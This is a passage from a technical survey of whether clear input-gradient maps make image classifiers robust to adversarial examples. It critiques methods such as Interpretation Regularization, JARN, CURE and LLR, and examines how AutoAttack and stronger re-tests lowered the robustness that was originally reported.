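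Robust accuracy fell as the scrambling increased. In the main MNIST comparison, which used the same attack, it was 66.9% with intact maps and 54.4% with fully scrambled ones. The gradients of the correct class's score also shrank. Smaller gradients alone should have made the networks more robust, so Noack and colleagues attribute the decline to the poorer targets.

The shrinking gradients are weaker evidence of robustness than they seem. Robustness depends on the gradient of the difference between two class scores, relative to the size of that difference (the margin). Noack and colleagues tracked the gradient of only one score and did not report margins. The margins may have shrunk too, since accuracy on unaltered digits fell from 98.1% to 97.4% over the same ten steps.

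Scrambling also makes a target harder to learn. The cosine similarity between the networks' gradients and their targets fell as more pixels were scrambled, so the networks with scrambled targets mostly failed to match them. The experiment therefore compares a meaningful pattern that a network can learn with a meaningless one that it mostly cannot. A fairer control would be a meaningless pattern that is easy to learn, such as one fixed arrangement of blotches for each digit.

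### Meaningful maps or inherited robustness?

Noack and colleagues conclude that the interpretability of a network's gradients is "a crucial factor for adversarial robustness". A rival explanation is that IR transfers robustness from the adversarially trained network to the new one, a form of distillation. The adversarially trained network responds weakly to the changes an attacker would exploit, and its gradient map shows how sensitive it is to each pixel. A network trained to match this map may become robust too, whether or not a person can make sense of the map.

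The controls cannot separate the two explanations. Maps from the ordinary network are less readable, but they also come from a network with no robustness to transfer. Scrambling a map both makes it unreadable and destroys its information about the robust network.

Chan, Tay and Ong (2019), in *What it Thinks is Important is Important*, used gradients to transfer robustness between networks. They started with an adversarially trained teacher network, replaced its last layer and retrained only that layer for a new dataset. Then they trained a student network on unaltered images. They trained a third network to distinguish the student's gradients from the teacher's, and trained the student to make its gradients harder to distinguish. A further penalty reduced the squared difference between the two networks' gradients for each image. The students became robust even when their architecture differed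 from the teacher's, and in some cases they were nearly as robust as a network adversarially trained from scratch.

Noack and colleagues offer two reasons to think that IR does more than distil. The first is that SmoothGrad maps usually worked better than plain maps from the same robust network. On CIFAR-10 the gain was 6.7 points at 4/255 and 6.1 at 8/255. They argue that SmoothGrad makes a map more like what a person would draw, so the gain must come from interpretability. Mangla and colleagues similarly report that finer saliency maps gave larger gains with their own method.

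But SmoothGrad also changes which network the student is copying. The average of a score's gradients over noisy copies of an image equals the gradient of the average score over those copies. A SmoothGrad map is therefore the plain gradient map of a smoothed version of the source network, and randomised smoothing is itself a defence. The smoothed map may be easier to read, but it also contains information about how the source behaves around the image, not only at it. On CIFAR-10, the noise typically moved an image an ℓ2 distance of about 8, while the source's adversarial training limited perturbations to 0.31.

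This could also explain why SmoothGrad raised accuracy at 4/255 from 16.7% to 28.0% when the maps came from an ordinary network. That network had not been adversarially trained, so its maps could not pass on the effects of such training, but smoothing had still altered the source.

The second reason is that the student sometimes outperformed its source on MNIST. With shifts of up to 0.25 per pixel, the IR network with SmoothGrad targets scored 41.2% and the source scored 32.1%. With shifts of up to 0.30, they scored 11.5% and 5.5%. If the student only inherited robustness, one might expect it to do worse than the source.

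However, these were ℓ∞ attacks, and the source had been trained only against ℓ2 attacks. For shifts of up to 0.20, the source was ahead, 73.0% to 66.9%. At 0.30, the network with fully scrambled targets also beat the source, with 7.6%, as did Jacobian regularisation, with 6.5%, so a network can beat the source at that size without a meaningful map. The result at 0.25 is stronger evidence that a meaningful map helps, because neither of those controls beat the source there. On CIFAR-10, no IR network beat the source in the table at any attack size.

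Chan and colleagues also found that students sometimes outperformed their teachers, both on unaltered images and under attack. The teachers were easier to outperform because they came from other datasets and had only one layer retrained. A student could still have learned from a teacher it outperformed.

The IR results show that the gradient's pattern, as well as its size, can affect robustness, but not that the useful part of the pattern is the part people find meaningful. To test that, researchers need target maps that people can interpret and that were not derived from a robust network.

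### Targets without a robust network

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, made such targets. They rejected robust teachers explicitly, on the grounds that using one to test whether clear gradients bring robustness would be circular. For every training image and every class *t*, they rewarded the network when the gradient of that class's score pointed in the same direction as a target *g*(*x*, *t*):

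$$L(x,y)+\lambda\sum_{t}\Big[1-\cos\big(\nabla_x f_t(x),\,g(x,t)\big)\Big]$$

This formula does not penalise the gradient's size, and the classifier trains only on unaltered images. The targets also differ between classes. This avoids one weakness of the edge-matching experiment by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, in which every class had the same target.

The simplest targets follow from the idea that the gradient for "horse" should point from the current image towards a horse. Ganz and colleagues chose a representative picture *r* for each class and set the target to *r* − *x*, the pixel-by-pixel difference between that picture and the image. They tried three kinds of representative:

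- one arbitrary training image of the class, the same for every input
- the average of all the training images of the class
- the image of the class closest to the current one, among a limited set of samples

Their fourth kind of target came from a diffusion model, a network that generates pictures by removing noise step by step. Such a model estimates the direction in which a noisy image *x*ₜ becomes more probable. It can do this for images in general or for images of one class, and the difference between the two directions gives the target:

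$$\nabla\log p(y\mid x_t)=\nabla\log p(x_t\mid y)-\nabla\log p(x_t)$$

The subtraction removes the changes that would make the picture a more likely image of any kind and leaves those that would make it more like a horse. With too little noise, the two directions are almost identical and people can't interpret their difference. With too much, the difference has little to do with the original image. Ganz and colleagues used an intermediate amount.

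They first checked by eye that following the trained networks' gradients towards a class produced recognisable features of that class, and then attacked the networks with AutoAttack. The table gives their results for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Unaltered accuracy | Under ℓ2 attack of 0.5 | Under ℓ∞ attack of 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.61% | 0% | 0% |
| Targets: one image per class | 79.46% | 46.63% | 13.50% |
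| Targets: class averages | 81.41% | 47.25% | 11.24% |
| Targets: nearest image of each class | 80.65% | 42.12% | 7.51% |
| Targets: diffusion model | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ2 | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |

All four kinds of target produced substantial robustness. None required an adversarially trained network, so distillation from such a network cannot explain these results. They are the best evidence so far that the gradient's direction affects robustness, although the training lowered ordinary accuracy by 12 to 15 points.

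The effect appeared with other architectures and datasets too. On STL-10, which has only 5,000 labelled training images, class averages gave 58.9% robust accuracy under the ℓ2 attack and diffusion targets gave 66.0%, compared with about 46% for adversarial training. Adversarial training needs a lot of data, and it reached only 55% accuracy even on unaltered STL-10 images. For a vision transformer trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, diffusion targets gave 61.0% robust accuracy under the ℓ2 attack, compared with 43.0% for adversarial training. The simpler targets gave the transformer only about 14–15% under the ℓ2 attack and almost 0% under the ℓ∞ attack.

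Ganz and colleagues also found that increasing the weight λ of the alignment reward gave clearer gradients and more robustness. They then added the reward to TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between a network's predictions for an image and its attacked copy. This raised accuracy at 8/255 from 43.5% to 45.8%.

### What else the targets change

Ganz and colleagues conclude that clear gradients and robustness imply each other. Their results show that training for certain gradient directions makes networks more robust. It is less certain that this works because the directions are meaningful to people, since the targets also impose a good deal of mathematical structure.

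Suppose a network matched the class-average targets exactly, with the gradient of each score equal to a constant *c* times *r* − *x*. For two classes *s* and *t*, the difference between their gradients would be

$$\nabla f_t(x)-\nabla f_s(x)=c\,(r_t-x)-c\,(r_s-x)=c\,(r_t-r_s)$$

The image *x* cancels out, so the difference is the same everywhere. The boundary between the two classes would be flat, with no steep slopes near the training images. In effect, the network would label an image by comparing its distances to the ten representatives. Such a network would classify photographs poorly, and a real network moves only partway towards this behaviour. But any movement in that direction makes the scores smoother, which is known to improve robustness.

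The ranking of the simple targets fits this account. The nearest image of a class produced the least robustness in the 18-layer network, even though it seems the most sensible picture to move towards. Unlike a fixed representative, the nearest image can change abruptly from one input to another. Ganz and colleagues did not ask people to rate the targets, so they cannot say which kind was most meaningful.

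Their two-dimensional example suggests another mechanism, similar to the tilted boundaries described by Kim and colleagues. The data lay along a line, with the two classes in alternating clusters. Ordinary training classified every test point correctly but put the boundary very close to the data, and a PGD attack reduced accuracy to zero. Training with nearest-neighbour targets, which always point along the line, moved the boundary away from the data and gave 75.5% accuracy under attack. In this example, an "aligned" gradient is one that follows the directions in which the data vary. People may easily recognise such directions in photographs, but the network's robustness does not depend on their doing so.

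The distillation objection partly applies to the diffusion targets. They approximate the gradients of a classifier that has to recognise *noisy* images and therefore ignore small disturbances. The targets may carry some of this tolerance of noise, even though no one trained the diffusion model against attacks. *DiffAug* (2023) found that adding noise to images and removing it with a diffusion model before classifying them produced both robustness and perceptually aligned gradients. *DiffAug* describes this as further evidence that the two occur together, but they would also occur together if handling noise well causes both. The three simpler kinds of target avoid this problem, so their lower scores are more informative here.

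Ganz and colleagues report neither an experiment with meaningless targets nor the size of the resulting gradients. Shuffling the pixels of all ten class averages in the same way would produce targets that people cannot recognise but that still differ by class and hardly vary between images. If those targets worked as well as the originals, smoothness would be the explanation. If they failed, it would still be unclear whether targets need to be recognisable to people or only to agree with the data.

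### Explanations that stay the same under attack

Boopathy and colleagues also argue that interpretability helps robustness, but they use "interpretability" to mean that explanations stay stable under attack. Their explanations are class activation maps, which show how much each region contributes to a class's score. The values in a class's map add up to that class's score, up to a constant.

Their main theorem follows from that property. Suppose the true class has a score of 8 and a rival has 3. To flip the label, the attacker has to lower the first score, raise the second, or both, by a total of at least 5. A score cannot change by more than the sum of the absolute changes in its map. The two maps together must therefore change by at least 5, or 2.5 on average. In general, for a true class *y* and a rival *y*′,

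$$\tfrac12\Big(\big\|I(x,y)-I(x',y)\big\|_1+\big\|I(x,y')-I(x',y')\big\|_1\Big)\;\ge\;\tfrac12\big(f_y(x)-f_{y'}(x)\big)$$

where *I*(*x*, *y*) is the map for class *y*. If training keeps the left side below the right for every allowed change, no attack can turn *y* into *y*′.

The theorem is correct, but it also holds for maps that explain nothing, such as one with the whole score in one corner and zeros everywhere else. Keeping that map stable would just mean keeping the score stable, which is close to the definition of robustness.

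Boopathy and colleagues add a training penalty on how much the maps change under the worst allowed perturbation. Since they don't know which rival class the attacker will choose, they weight each one by the probability the network gives it on the altered image. One version, Int, searches for the perturbation that changes the maps most, while the other, Int2, searches for the one that raises the classification loss most, as adversarial training does. Both versions still minimise the ordinary loss on unaltered images.

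They tested each network with PGD on 200 images. The attacks at 0.3 and 8/255 match the limits used in training.

| Training | MNIST at 0.3 | MNIST at 0.4 | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10 at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 0% | 76.5% | 6.0% |
| Adversarial training | 89.0% | 0% | 72.0% | 17.0% |
| Stable map for the true class only | 12.5% | 8.0% | 68.5% | 6.5% |
| Int | 79.0% | 14.0% | 73.5% | 27.0% |
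| Int2 | 84.5% | 38.5% | 69.0% | 29.0% |
| Int2 with adversarial training | 84.0% | 62.0% | 68.0% | 33.5% |

In the third row, stabilising only the explanation for the true class gave almost no robustness on CIFAR-10. An attacker can leave that map unchanged and raise the rival class's score instead, so a defence has to control both scores. This fits the theorem, but it also means that a network can give a perfectly stable explanation of the correct label and still be easy to fool. An earlier method that stabilises Integrated Gradients maps did no better, with 0.5% accuracy under attack on MNIST at a perturbation size of 0.3.

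Boopathy and colleagues say that their method outperforms adversarial training against large perturbations, but the adversarially trained network they compared it with on CIFAR-10 looks weak. That network scored 17.0% at 8/255, while the smaller network that Ganz and colleagues adversarially trained for the same limit scored 37.6% under AutoAttack, a stronger test.

Int and Int2 work much like adversarial training. They search for harmful perturbations during training, but penalise the changes those perturbations cause in the maps instead of the loss. Their success shows that this method can produce a robust network, but it is little evidence of whether people can use the maps. *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?* scores each network separately on the two kinds of robustness. It found that altering how an explanation responds to small changes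 could produce completely different patterns in the maps, spread over more pixels in one version and concentrated on fewer in another.

### Training networks to ignore unimportant pixels

Saliency-guided training, introduced in 2021, is designed to produce cleaner gradient maps without a target map to match. At each step it finds the pixels with the smallest gradients, replaces them with random values and penalises the network if its predicted probabilities change. The network learns to rely on the pixels that already affect its output most. Two groups tested whether this also makes networks robust and reached opposite conclusions.

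Karkehabadi (2023), in *Does Saliency-Based Training bring Robustness for Deep Neural Networks in Image Classification?*, replaced half the pixels of each image during training. Accuracy on unaltered images hardly changed, but the networks became more vulnerable to FGSM, PGD and a similar iterative attack on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Karkehabadi suggests that the training concentrates the network's sensitivity on the main object, which gives the attacker a better target.

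Guesmi, Aswani and Shafique (2024), in *Exploring the Interplay of Interpretability and Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, found large improvements instead. On MNIST, with PGD shifts of up to 0.2, accuracy was 16.4% after ordinary training and 49.1% after saliency-guided training. When they masked adversarial examples rather than ordinary images and also trained on those examples, accuracy rose to 55.7%.

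The disagreement could come from the networks, the optimisers or the share of pixels replaced. Guesmi and colleagues replaced only 10% or 20% of the pixels on CIFAR-10, but on MNIST they also tried 50%, as Karkehabadi did, and still saw an improvement under FGSM, so the share alone does not explain it. Their comparison with adversarial training is not informative, because their adversarially trained network, which was trained on one-step examples, scored 8.3% at a perturbation size of 0.2, worse than the undefended one. The PGD-trained digit classifier of Boopathy and colleagues scored 92.5% at that size. The results are so sensitive to the setup that saliency-guided training does not firmly support either side.

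Wang, Nayyem and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability-Guided Defense*, penalise gradients only at pixels that seem irrelevant. They find these pixels with LIME, which hides parts of an image, records how the network's output changes and fits a simple linear model to the results. They flag a pixel as spurious if it is highly important to the network but not to a reference network, if its gradient is unusually large, or if its importance varies too much between altered copies of the image. During training, they mask the flagged pixels, penalise the squared gradients there and add FGSM examples. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy from 44.1% to 71.4% under PGD at 0.01, and from 22.0% to 50.1% under FGSM at 0.03.

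Wang and colleagues applied all three measures together and give no figures for each one alone, so adversarial training might account for most of the gain. They also derive a lower bound on the change an attacker needs, but they leave the flagged pixels out of the gradient's norm, assuming that training has made their gradients small. An ℓ∞ attacker can still alter all of those pixels, and small gradients add up. If 500 flagged pixels each have a gradient of 0.002, the bound omits a contribution of 1.0 to the ℓ1 norm.

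People can also mark the important regions of an image. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) uses human or automatic importance maps to guide adversarial training, so that it preserves useful features it would otherwise discard. In photographs of birds, the automatic maps sometimes include a hummingbird feeder, which helps to predict the label, while the human maps mark only the bird. Compared with other adversarial training methods that use similar amounts of computation, the guided networks were more accurate on unaltered images, but their robust accuracy was only comparable. In this case, human judgement about which parts of an image matter mainly reduced the loss of clean accuracy that adversarial training causes.

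## What happened when stronger attacks were used

A successful attack proves that an image has an adversarial example nearby, but a failed attack may have missed one. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the network's true robustness, and adding another attack can lower it but never raise it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, point out that an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to show that no method can.

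Weak gradient attacks are especially likely to overestimate the robustness of methods that change the input gradient. Training may flatten the loss only at the image itself, as saturation does, and a weak attack may then miss adversarial examples nearby. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) warn in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* that small gradients can therefore give a false sense of robustness.

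### Obfuscated gradients

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted in 2018 by ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The inventors had tested all nine against white-box attacks, but none came with a mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on what the researchers call obfuscated gradients, meaning that the defence deprives an attacker of a useful gradient. The researchers defeated six of the seven completely and one partially, while staying within the inventors' limits on image changes.

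The attackers had a way around each kind of obfuscation. Some defences cleaned the image with an operation that has no usable derivative, so the attackers ran the operation normally but computed gradients as if it left the image unchanged. Where a defence altered images at random, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. Where gradients vanished or exploded in a long chain of computations, they rewrote the problem in other variables to avoid the chain. Ordinary PGD-based adversarial training, one of the two defences that did not rely on obfuscation, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attacker could shift each pixel by up to 0.031 (about 8/255).

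Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs:

- One-step attacks succeed more often than attacks with many steps.
- Attacks that do not use the network's gradients succeed more often than white-box attacks.
- Attacks fail on some images even with no limit on the size of the change.
- Random search finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- Allowing larger changes does not make attacks succeed more often.

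Any of these signs suggests that a gradient attack is missing adversarial examples, but a defence can show none of them and still be weak. Athalye and colleagues said the list might not cover every case. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) report in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers nevertheless came to treat the list as a sufficient test, and argue that it cannot be sufficient.

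### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, wanted a standard test that nobody had to tune for each new defence. AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as robust only if all four fail:

1. Auto-PGD with the usual cross-entropy loss. Ordinary PGD can stall if someone chooses a poor step size. Auto-PGD starts with large steps, halves them when progress slows, and then resumes from the best image it has found.
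2. Auto-PGD with a loss that ignores the scale of the scores. This loss divides the correct class's lead by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. With scores of 8, 3 and 1, the ratio is 5/7, and multiplying every score by 10 leaves it at 5/7. The cross-entropy gradient would almost vanish. AutoAttack uses a variant that aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that flips the label.
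4. Square Attack, which uses no gradients. It tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help, with up to 5,000 queries to the network.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks that involved no randomness. For 48, robust accuracy was lower than originally reported. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight.

A network's measured robustness can depend heavily on which attack is used. Auto-PGD left one CIFAR-10 network with 89.5% accuracy when it used the cross-entropy loss and 0% when it used the scale-free loss. Another network was discontinuous, which makes gradients unreliable. FAB left its accuracy unchanged at 79.3%, the two versions of Auto-PGD reduced it to 40.0% and 32.3%, and Square Attack reduced it to 20.4%. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence, not as the strongest possible attack.

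### JARN: training gradients to look like photographs

One of the networks that did worst under AutoAttack came from a direct test of whether clear gradients bring robustness. Chan, Tay and colleagues (2019), in *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness*, trained classifiers to have input gradients that resemble natural images. Three of them also ran the experiment that transferred robustness between networks by matching gradients, but this method, JARN, needs no robust teacher. It borrows from generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes pictures and another tries to distinguish them from real ones. Each training step works as follows:

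1. Add a little random noise to the training images and compute the classifier's ordinary loss.
2. Backpropagate the loss to the pixels to get the input gradient.
3. Pass the gradient through a very small "adaptor" network that converts its values to the range of an image.
4. Have another network, the discriminator, estimate whether its input is a training image or an adapted gradient.
5. Update the classifier to label images correctly and also to fool the discriminator. Every so often, update the discriminator to make it harder to fool.

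Chan and colleagues applied this procedure during the last quarter of training. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to 8/255.

| Training | Unaltered accuracy | FGSM | PGD, 5 steps | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 13.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random noise only | 94.0% | 67.4% | 44.6% | 19.7% | 7.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 95.7% | 28.3% | 0.05% | 0% | 0% |
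| JARN | 93.9% | 67.2% | 50.0% | 27.6% | 15.5% |
| One-step adversarial training | 91.7% | 94.5% | 0.25% | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| JARN with one-step adversarial training | 84.8% | 65.7% | 60.1% | 51.8% | 46.7% |
| Seven-step adversarial training | 87.3% | 56.2% | 55.5% | 47.3% | 45.9% |

JARN's accuracy almost halved each time the number of attack steps doubled, so there was little reason to think it would stop falling at 15.5%. Croce and Hein retrained the network using the official code. Their copy correctly classified 93.79% of unaltered test images, but only 0.26% (26 of 10,000) under AutoAttack.

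JARN's gradients were not hidden, since Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, which uses gradients, left only 2.1% accuracy, while the gradient-free Square Attack left 71.4%. Chan and colleagues' attack seems to have failed mainly because it took too few steps or used a poor step size. They had looked for gradient masking by attacking JARN with examples made for other networks. Those examples worked less well than the white-box attack, so Chan and colleagues concluded that JARN's robustness did not come from masking. They may well have been right about masking, but comparing two attacks could not show that both were too weak.

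JARN's results on MNIST also look suspicious. Chan and colleagues report 98.1% accuracy for shifts of up to 0.3 per pixel, although JARN used no adversarial examples in training. Croce and Hein did not test JARN on MNIST, but the best of the nine MNIST networks they tested with shifts of that size kept 94.0% accuracy.

### What JARN's failure means for the claim

JARN is evidence against the idea that making gradients look natural is enough to make a network robust. Even the original 15.5% gave the idea only modest support, because training with random noise alone, which is part of JARN's method, reached 7.5%.

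The theory behind JARN also has a gap. Chan and colleagues cite a theorem by Etmann, Lunz and colleagues in which better alignment between gradient and image raises an upper limit on an estimate of robustness, but a network can have a higher limit without being more robust.

The failure is weaker evidence about gradient maps that explain a decision. Chan and colleagues prove that, under idealised assumptions, their image-likeness term is lowest when the adapted gradient exactly copies the image. Such a map would look clear but show nothing about how the network chose its label. Nobody asked people to use JARN's maps, and Croce and Hein did not report how the retrained network's maps looked. Ganz and colleagues rewarded gradients that pointed towards particular classes, and their best such network kept 24% accuracy under AutoAttack at the same limit, so shaping the gradient's direction can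 help even though JARN's method did not.

Chan and colleagues also conclude that making gradients look like images protects a network better than making them small, since their gradient-penalised network had 0% accuracy under attack. But that network was more accurate on unaltered images than the ordinary one, which suggests that the penalty was weak. Finlay and Oberman used a stronger penalty, which lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 4.6 points, and their network was 41.3% accurate under their attacks.

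### JARN combined with adversarial training

JARN looks more promising when combined with one-step adversarial training. In Chan and colleagues' table, the combination scored 46.7% under 20-step PGD, slightly above the 45.9% for seven-step adversarial training, and each pass through the data took less than half as long. Neither JARN nor one-step training alone scored close to 46.7%.

The combined network's lead over the network with seven-step training may disappear under a stronger attack. Between 10 and 20 PGD steps, the combined network lost 5.1 points, while the other lost 1.4. If both trends continued, the combined network would soon fall behind. The AutoAttack result of 0.26% is only for plain JARN, so it doesn't show which of these two networks is more robust.

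The noise in JARN's training could also explain much of the benefit. One-step adversarial training often fails when the attack starts exactly at the image, and a random starting point can prevent this. In *Fast Is Better than Free* (2020), Wong and colleagues used a random start without training the gradients to resemble images. They reported 46.1% accuracy under attack, and Croce and Hein measured 43.2% with stronger attacks. Chan and colleagues do not report results for a network trained with noise and one-step examples but no discriminator, which would have separated the effect of the noise from that of the discriminator.

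### Clear gradients that fooled AutoAttack

A more recent case is harder to attribute to careless testing. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's defence, *Ensemble everything everywhere*, feeds a classifier noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several of its layers. It does not penalise gradients, but its gradients are unusually meaningful. Following them from a blank image towards "cat" produces catlike features. Many people would take this as a sign of robustness, and the defence reached 61.8% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255.

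Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, reduced the defence's accuracy under attack to about 11% on 100 test images. Its rule for combining layers masked gradients, so they replaced the rule with a plain average, made adversarial examples for that simpler network and used them on the original. This lowered accuracy to 32.6%. Averaging gradients over random draws lowered it to 27.5%, and more steps and a different loss lowered it to about 11%.

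Zhang and colleagues conclude that arguments from interpretability are "by no means a trustworthy signal of robustness". Their result bears on the claim more directly than JARN's because the gradients contained recognisable features of the target class. It also shows that AutoAttack can greatly overestimate robustness when a defence uses randomness or unusual operations.

### Controlling the loss around an image

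Two other methods did much better under AutoAttack. Both control how the loss behaves near an image and ignore what the gradient looks like.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues developed curvature regularisation (CURE) after finding that adversarial training makes the loss much less curved. Suppose that the loss has to rise by *c* before the label changes, that its gradient has length *G*, and that its greatest curvature is ν. If a quadratic approximation holds, the loss can rise by at most *Gr* + ½ν*r*² at a distance *r*. An attacker therefore has to move at least

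$$r_{\min}=\frac{G}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{G^2}}-1\right)$$

When *G* and *c* are both 1, this distance approaches 1 as the curvature ν approaches zero. It is 0.5 when ν is 4 and 0.33 when ν is 12, although the gradient at the image is the same in every case.

CURE penalises the squared difference between the loss gradient at the image and the gradient at a nearby point in the FGSM direction. After 20 passes of fine-tuning, a large CIFAR-10 network had 41.4% accuracy under 20-step PGD. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues then tried 100 steps, under which accuracy was 41.1%, and a gradient-free attack, under which it was 44.5%.

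Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, control a whole neighbourhood. They define γ as the loss's largest departure from a straight-line prediction within the allowed distance:

$$\gamma(\varepsilon,x)=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big|L(x+\delta)-L(x)-\delta\cdot\nabla L(x)\big|$$

An allowed change to the input can alter the loss by at most the change that a straight-line approximation predicts plus γ, the largest error in that approximation. Local linearity regularisation (LLR) searches for the point where this error is greatest, then penalises both the error and the predicted change there. This search makes LLR resemble adversarial training, but it needs fewer steps. On ImageNet, LLR used two steps and took 7 hours, while adversarial training used 30 steps and took 36 hours. Under attacks of size 4/255, accuracy was 47.0%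 with LLR and 39.7% with adversarial training.

| Method | What training controls | Reported on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| JARN | Whether the gradient looks like an image | 15.5% | 0.26% |
| CURE | How much the gradient changes between two nearby points | 41.4% | 38.50% |
| LLR | Straightness and slope of the loss throughout the neighbourhood | 52.81% | 52.84% |

LLR's network was the only one of the 49 whose reported accuracy AutoAttack did not lower.

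Controlling the loss across the neighbourhood probably explains part of this pattern. When the loss is nearly straight, a few gradient steps find almost the worst allowed change, so even a weak attack gives a fair estimate of robustness. Qin and colleagues provide the best evidence that straightness also makes a network more robust. When both methods used two search steps during training, adversarial training produced a jagged loss and 0% accuracy under their strongest attack, while penalising γ alone produced a smooth loss and 44.5% accuracy.

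Another part of the difference comes from how thorough the original tests were. Qin and colleagues' most compute-intensive attack used 200 steps and 180 random restarts, so there were few successful attacks left for AutoAttack to find. The networks also differed. LLR used a smooth activation function, and when Qin and colleagues retrained CURE with the same function and a different learning-rate schedule, its accuracy under their strongest attack was 45.4%, compared with 37.6% for the published version.

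Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues penalised gradient size only at unaltered images, and their smooth transformer still kept 51.6% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack at 4/255. Training therefore does not have to control the neighbourhood around each image explicitly. JARN may have fallen short because it did not directly limit the gradient's size or how quickly it changes.

The CURE and LLR experiments do not test whether interpretability brings robustness, because neither training method rewards clear input-gradient maps. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues show images of house numbers whose adversarial versions resemble other digits, but they did not measure the resemblance.

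### Current standing and missing tests

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks CIFAR-10 networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack or any stronger reported attack. In spring 2026 the highest accuracy at 8/255 was 73.71%, for a very large adversarially trained network that also learned from 300 million synthetic images. A modified version of that network scored 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under an adapted attack. Of the 99 networks listed, LLR ranked 69th, CURE 87th and JARN 97th, while an ordinary network ranked last. The leader's size and extra data may account for much of its 21-point lead over LLR.

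Several gradient-regularisation results do not appear on that list.

| Result | Main or strongest attacks in the original tests |
|---|---|
| Ross and Doshi-Velez's gradient penalty | Repeated targeted gradient-sign steps; JSMA |
| Jakubovitz and Giryes's Jacobian penalty | DeepFool |
| Hoffman and colleagues' Jacobian penalty | PGD; Carlini and Wagner's attack |
| Finlay and Oberman's two-point penalty | Worst result from four attacks, one without gradients |
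| Noack and colleagues' Interpretation Regularization | 40-step PGD |
| JARN with one-step adversarial training | 20-step PGD |

Other researchers may have re-tested some of these networks. Moshe and colleagues ran AutoAttack against their own networks trained with Hoffman and colleagues' penalty, but did not state the attack's size. Of the six sets of figures, Finlay and Oberman's are probably the most accurate, because they come from a combination of different kinds of attack. Ross and Doshi-Velez's are the least certain.

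### Checks for a new result

A reader can apply most of the lessons from these cases without running any code:

- Find the norm and size of the allowed change.
- Look for results with increasing numbers of attack steps. The accuracy should level off, and JARN's did not.
- Look for AutoAttack or a similar mixture that includes an attack without gradients. An image should count as robust only if every attack fails.
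- If the defence uses randomness or an operation with poor derivatives, look for an attack designed around that feature.
- Compare the adversarially trained baseline with published figures for the same dataset and limit, since a weak baseline makes any new method look good.
- Check that the researchers verified the attack as well. The first version of Zhang and colleagues' re-test contained a bug that allowed changes up to ten times too large. Zhang and colleagues now save the altered images and use a separate program to test the defence on them.
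- If the result is about interpretability, check that the researchers assessed the explanations of the same network they attacked. They should also have trained a control network with the same noise and penalties but a meaningless target.

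## Whether robust networks have clearer gradient maps

*Ensemble everything everywhere* had recognisable gradients but little robustness. There is much better evidence for the reverse pattern, that networks that really are robust have clear gradient maps. Researchers have reported this pattern for several defences, and part of it has a mathematical explanation. It is also the subject of three of the eleven papers that Räuker and colleagues cite for the claim that interpretable networks are robust.

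### What researchers saw

Tsipras and colleagues plotted the loss gradients of networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of animal photographs from ImageNet. They rescaled the values and clipped the extremes, but did nothing else to clean up the maps. Although the difference between robust and ordinary networks was clearly visible, they did not measure it, and they called the experiments "only exploratory".

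Their mathematical example suggests how robustness could simplify a gradient map. Each input has one feature that matches the label 95% of the time and many others that are each only very weakly related to it. An ordinary classifier does best by averaging the weak features, which together predict the label more than 99% of the time, so its gradient spreads over all of them. But an attacker can reverse every weak feature with a tiny change. A robust classifier has to rely on the strong feature, so its gradient points along that feature alone. It loses some ordinary accuracy as a result, scoring 95% on both ordinary and robust accuracy, whereas a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy.

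Tsipras and colleagues found something similar in linear classifiers that tell 5s from 7s. Ordinary training gave weight to pixels only weakly related to the label, while adversarial training gave them none. They also produced a robust classifier without adversarial training by restricting an ordinary one to the pixels that predict the label relatively well. In this small case, simplifying the classifier did make it more robust. However, they chose the pixels for their predictive strength, and nobody checked whether the simplified classifier was easier to understand.

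Kaur and colleagues asked whether clear gradients depend on adversarial training. They applied randomised smoothing to a 50-layer ImageNet network trained on noisy images. They then altered photographs by an ℓ2 distance of up to 40 to raise the score of a randomly chosen class. This produced recognisable features of the chosen class with both the smoothed network and an adversarially trained one, but grainy pictures with an ordinary network. With more smoothing noise, the changes tended to form a single object instead of scattered parts. The results were not always coherent, and one picture of a solar dish contained several overlapping dishes.

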